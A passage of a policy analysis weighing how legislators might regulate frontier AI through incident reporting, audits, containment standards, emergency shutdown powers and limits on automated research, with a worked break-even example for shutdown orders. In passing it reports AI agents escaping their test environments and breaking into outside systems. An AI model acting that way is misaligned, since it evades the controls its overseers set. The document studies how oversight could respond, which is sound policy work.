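| Containment standards | Poor isolation causes escapes, and the standard would improve it | Moderate to high | Partly, since developers will have rebuilt their test environments |
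| Emergency shutdown | A particular model poses an imminent danger | Very high for each mistaken order | Quickly, but not the users' losses |
| Limits on automated AI research | Automation creates a danger that a limit in one state would reduce | Potentially enormous | Legally yes, but not the lost research |

Officials already have enough evidence to mandate wider incident reporting. They have to show that information is lacking, and the disputed count of OpenAI's incidents is good evidence that it is.

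The best evidence for mandating audits is that Anthropic's own checks missed open internet connections. The supply of auditors is a bigger obstacle than the evidence. Audits remain voluntary in California, although Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help a company limit its legal liability. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for its independent verification organisations, so an earlier mandate would require developers to hire organisations the state had not yet approved.

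Legislators need evidence about what causes escapes before they set a containment standard. Open connections explain Anthropic's four incidents, but AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents found their own way out. A law requiring one technical fix might address only some of these cases. Legislators could instead prohibit unapproved connections to outside systems, let developers choose how to prevent them, and have an outside party check the result. This approach requires less knowledge of causes, but legislators would still have to show that such checks reduce escapes, for example by introducing them in stages.

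Shutdown powers are unusual because officials can create the power long before they have evidence to use it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which an order would take effect immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. These safeguards limit the harm from creating the power, but the "compelling evidence" standard does not specify how probable the catastrophe must be before officials act.

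Suppose that shutting down a harmless model for a week costs $1 billion, and that failing to shut down a dangerous one costs $49 billion. Under the formula, officials should act once the probability of danger reaches 2%. Now suppose that a real emergency occurs in one month out of 1,000, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of those months and a false alarm in 1% of all others. In 10,000 months there would be nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so each alarm would have about an 8% chance of being real. Because that exceeds 2%, officials would be right to shut the model down after each alarm, even though about eleven out of twelve shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary.

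Few governments would keep using a power with that record, and few courts would regard an 8% chance as compelling evidence. Legislators could reduce the conflict by allowing less disruptive measures first, such as cutting an agent's internet access for a few hours while staff check the alarm. They should also define the trigger more precisely. A July 2026 bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", without specifying how likely the catastrophe must be.

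Limits on automated research are the hardest case. Automated research could cause the most severe harm, possibly irreversible, which is a reason to act on weak evidence. But a mistaken limit could also do enormous harm, and a limit in California might only move the research elsewhere. Such research is also hard to define, because "AI that designs AI" could include a model that fixes one line of a researcher's code. Break-even analysis does not settle the question, since an advocate can justify almost any limit by imagining a large enough disaster.

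Legislators could require reporting immediately and specify in the same law which findings would bring stricter duties into force. For example, a containment standard might take effect if agents broke into more than five outside systems per 100,000 runs with internet access, and lapse after three years below that rate unless the legislature renewed it. Companies would know the conditions in advance, and officials would not need a new political fight after each incident. But a developer could stay below the threshold by not looking for break-ins, so the law would also need to apply the standard to any developer whose monitoring missed too many simulated break-ins planted in its records by an outside team.
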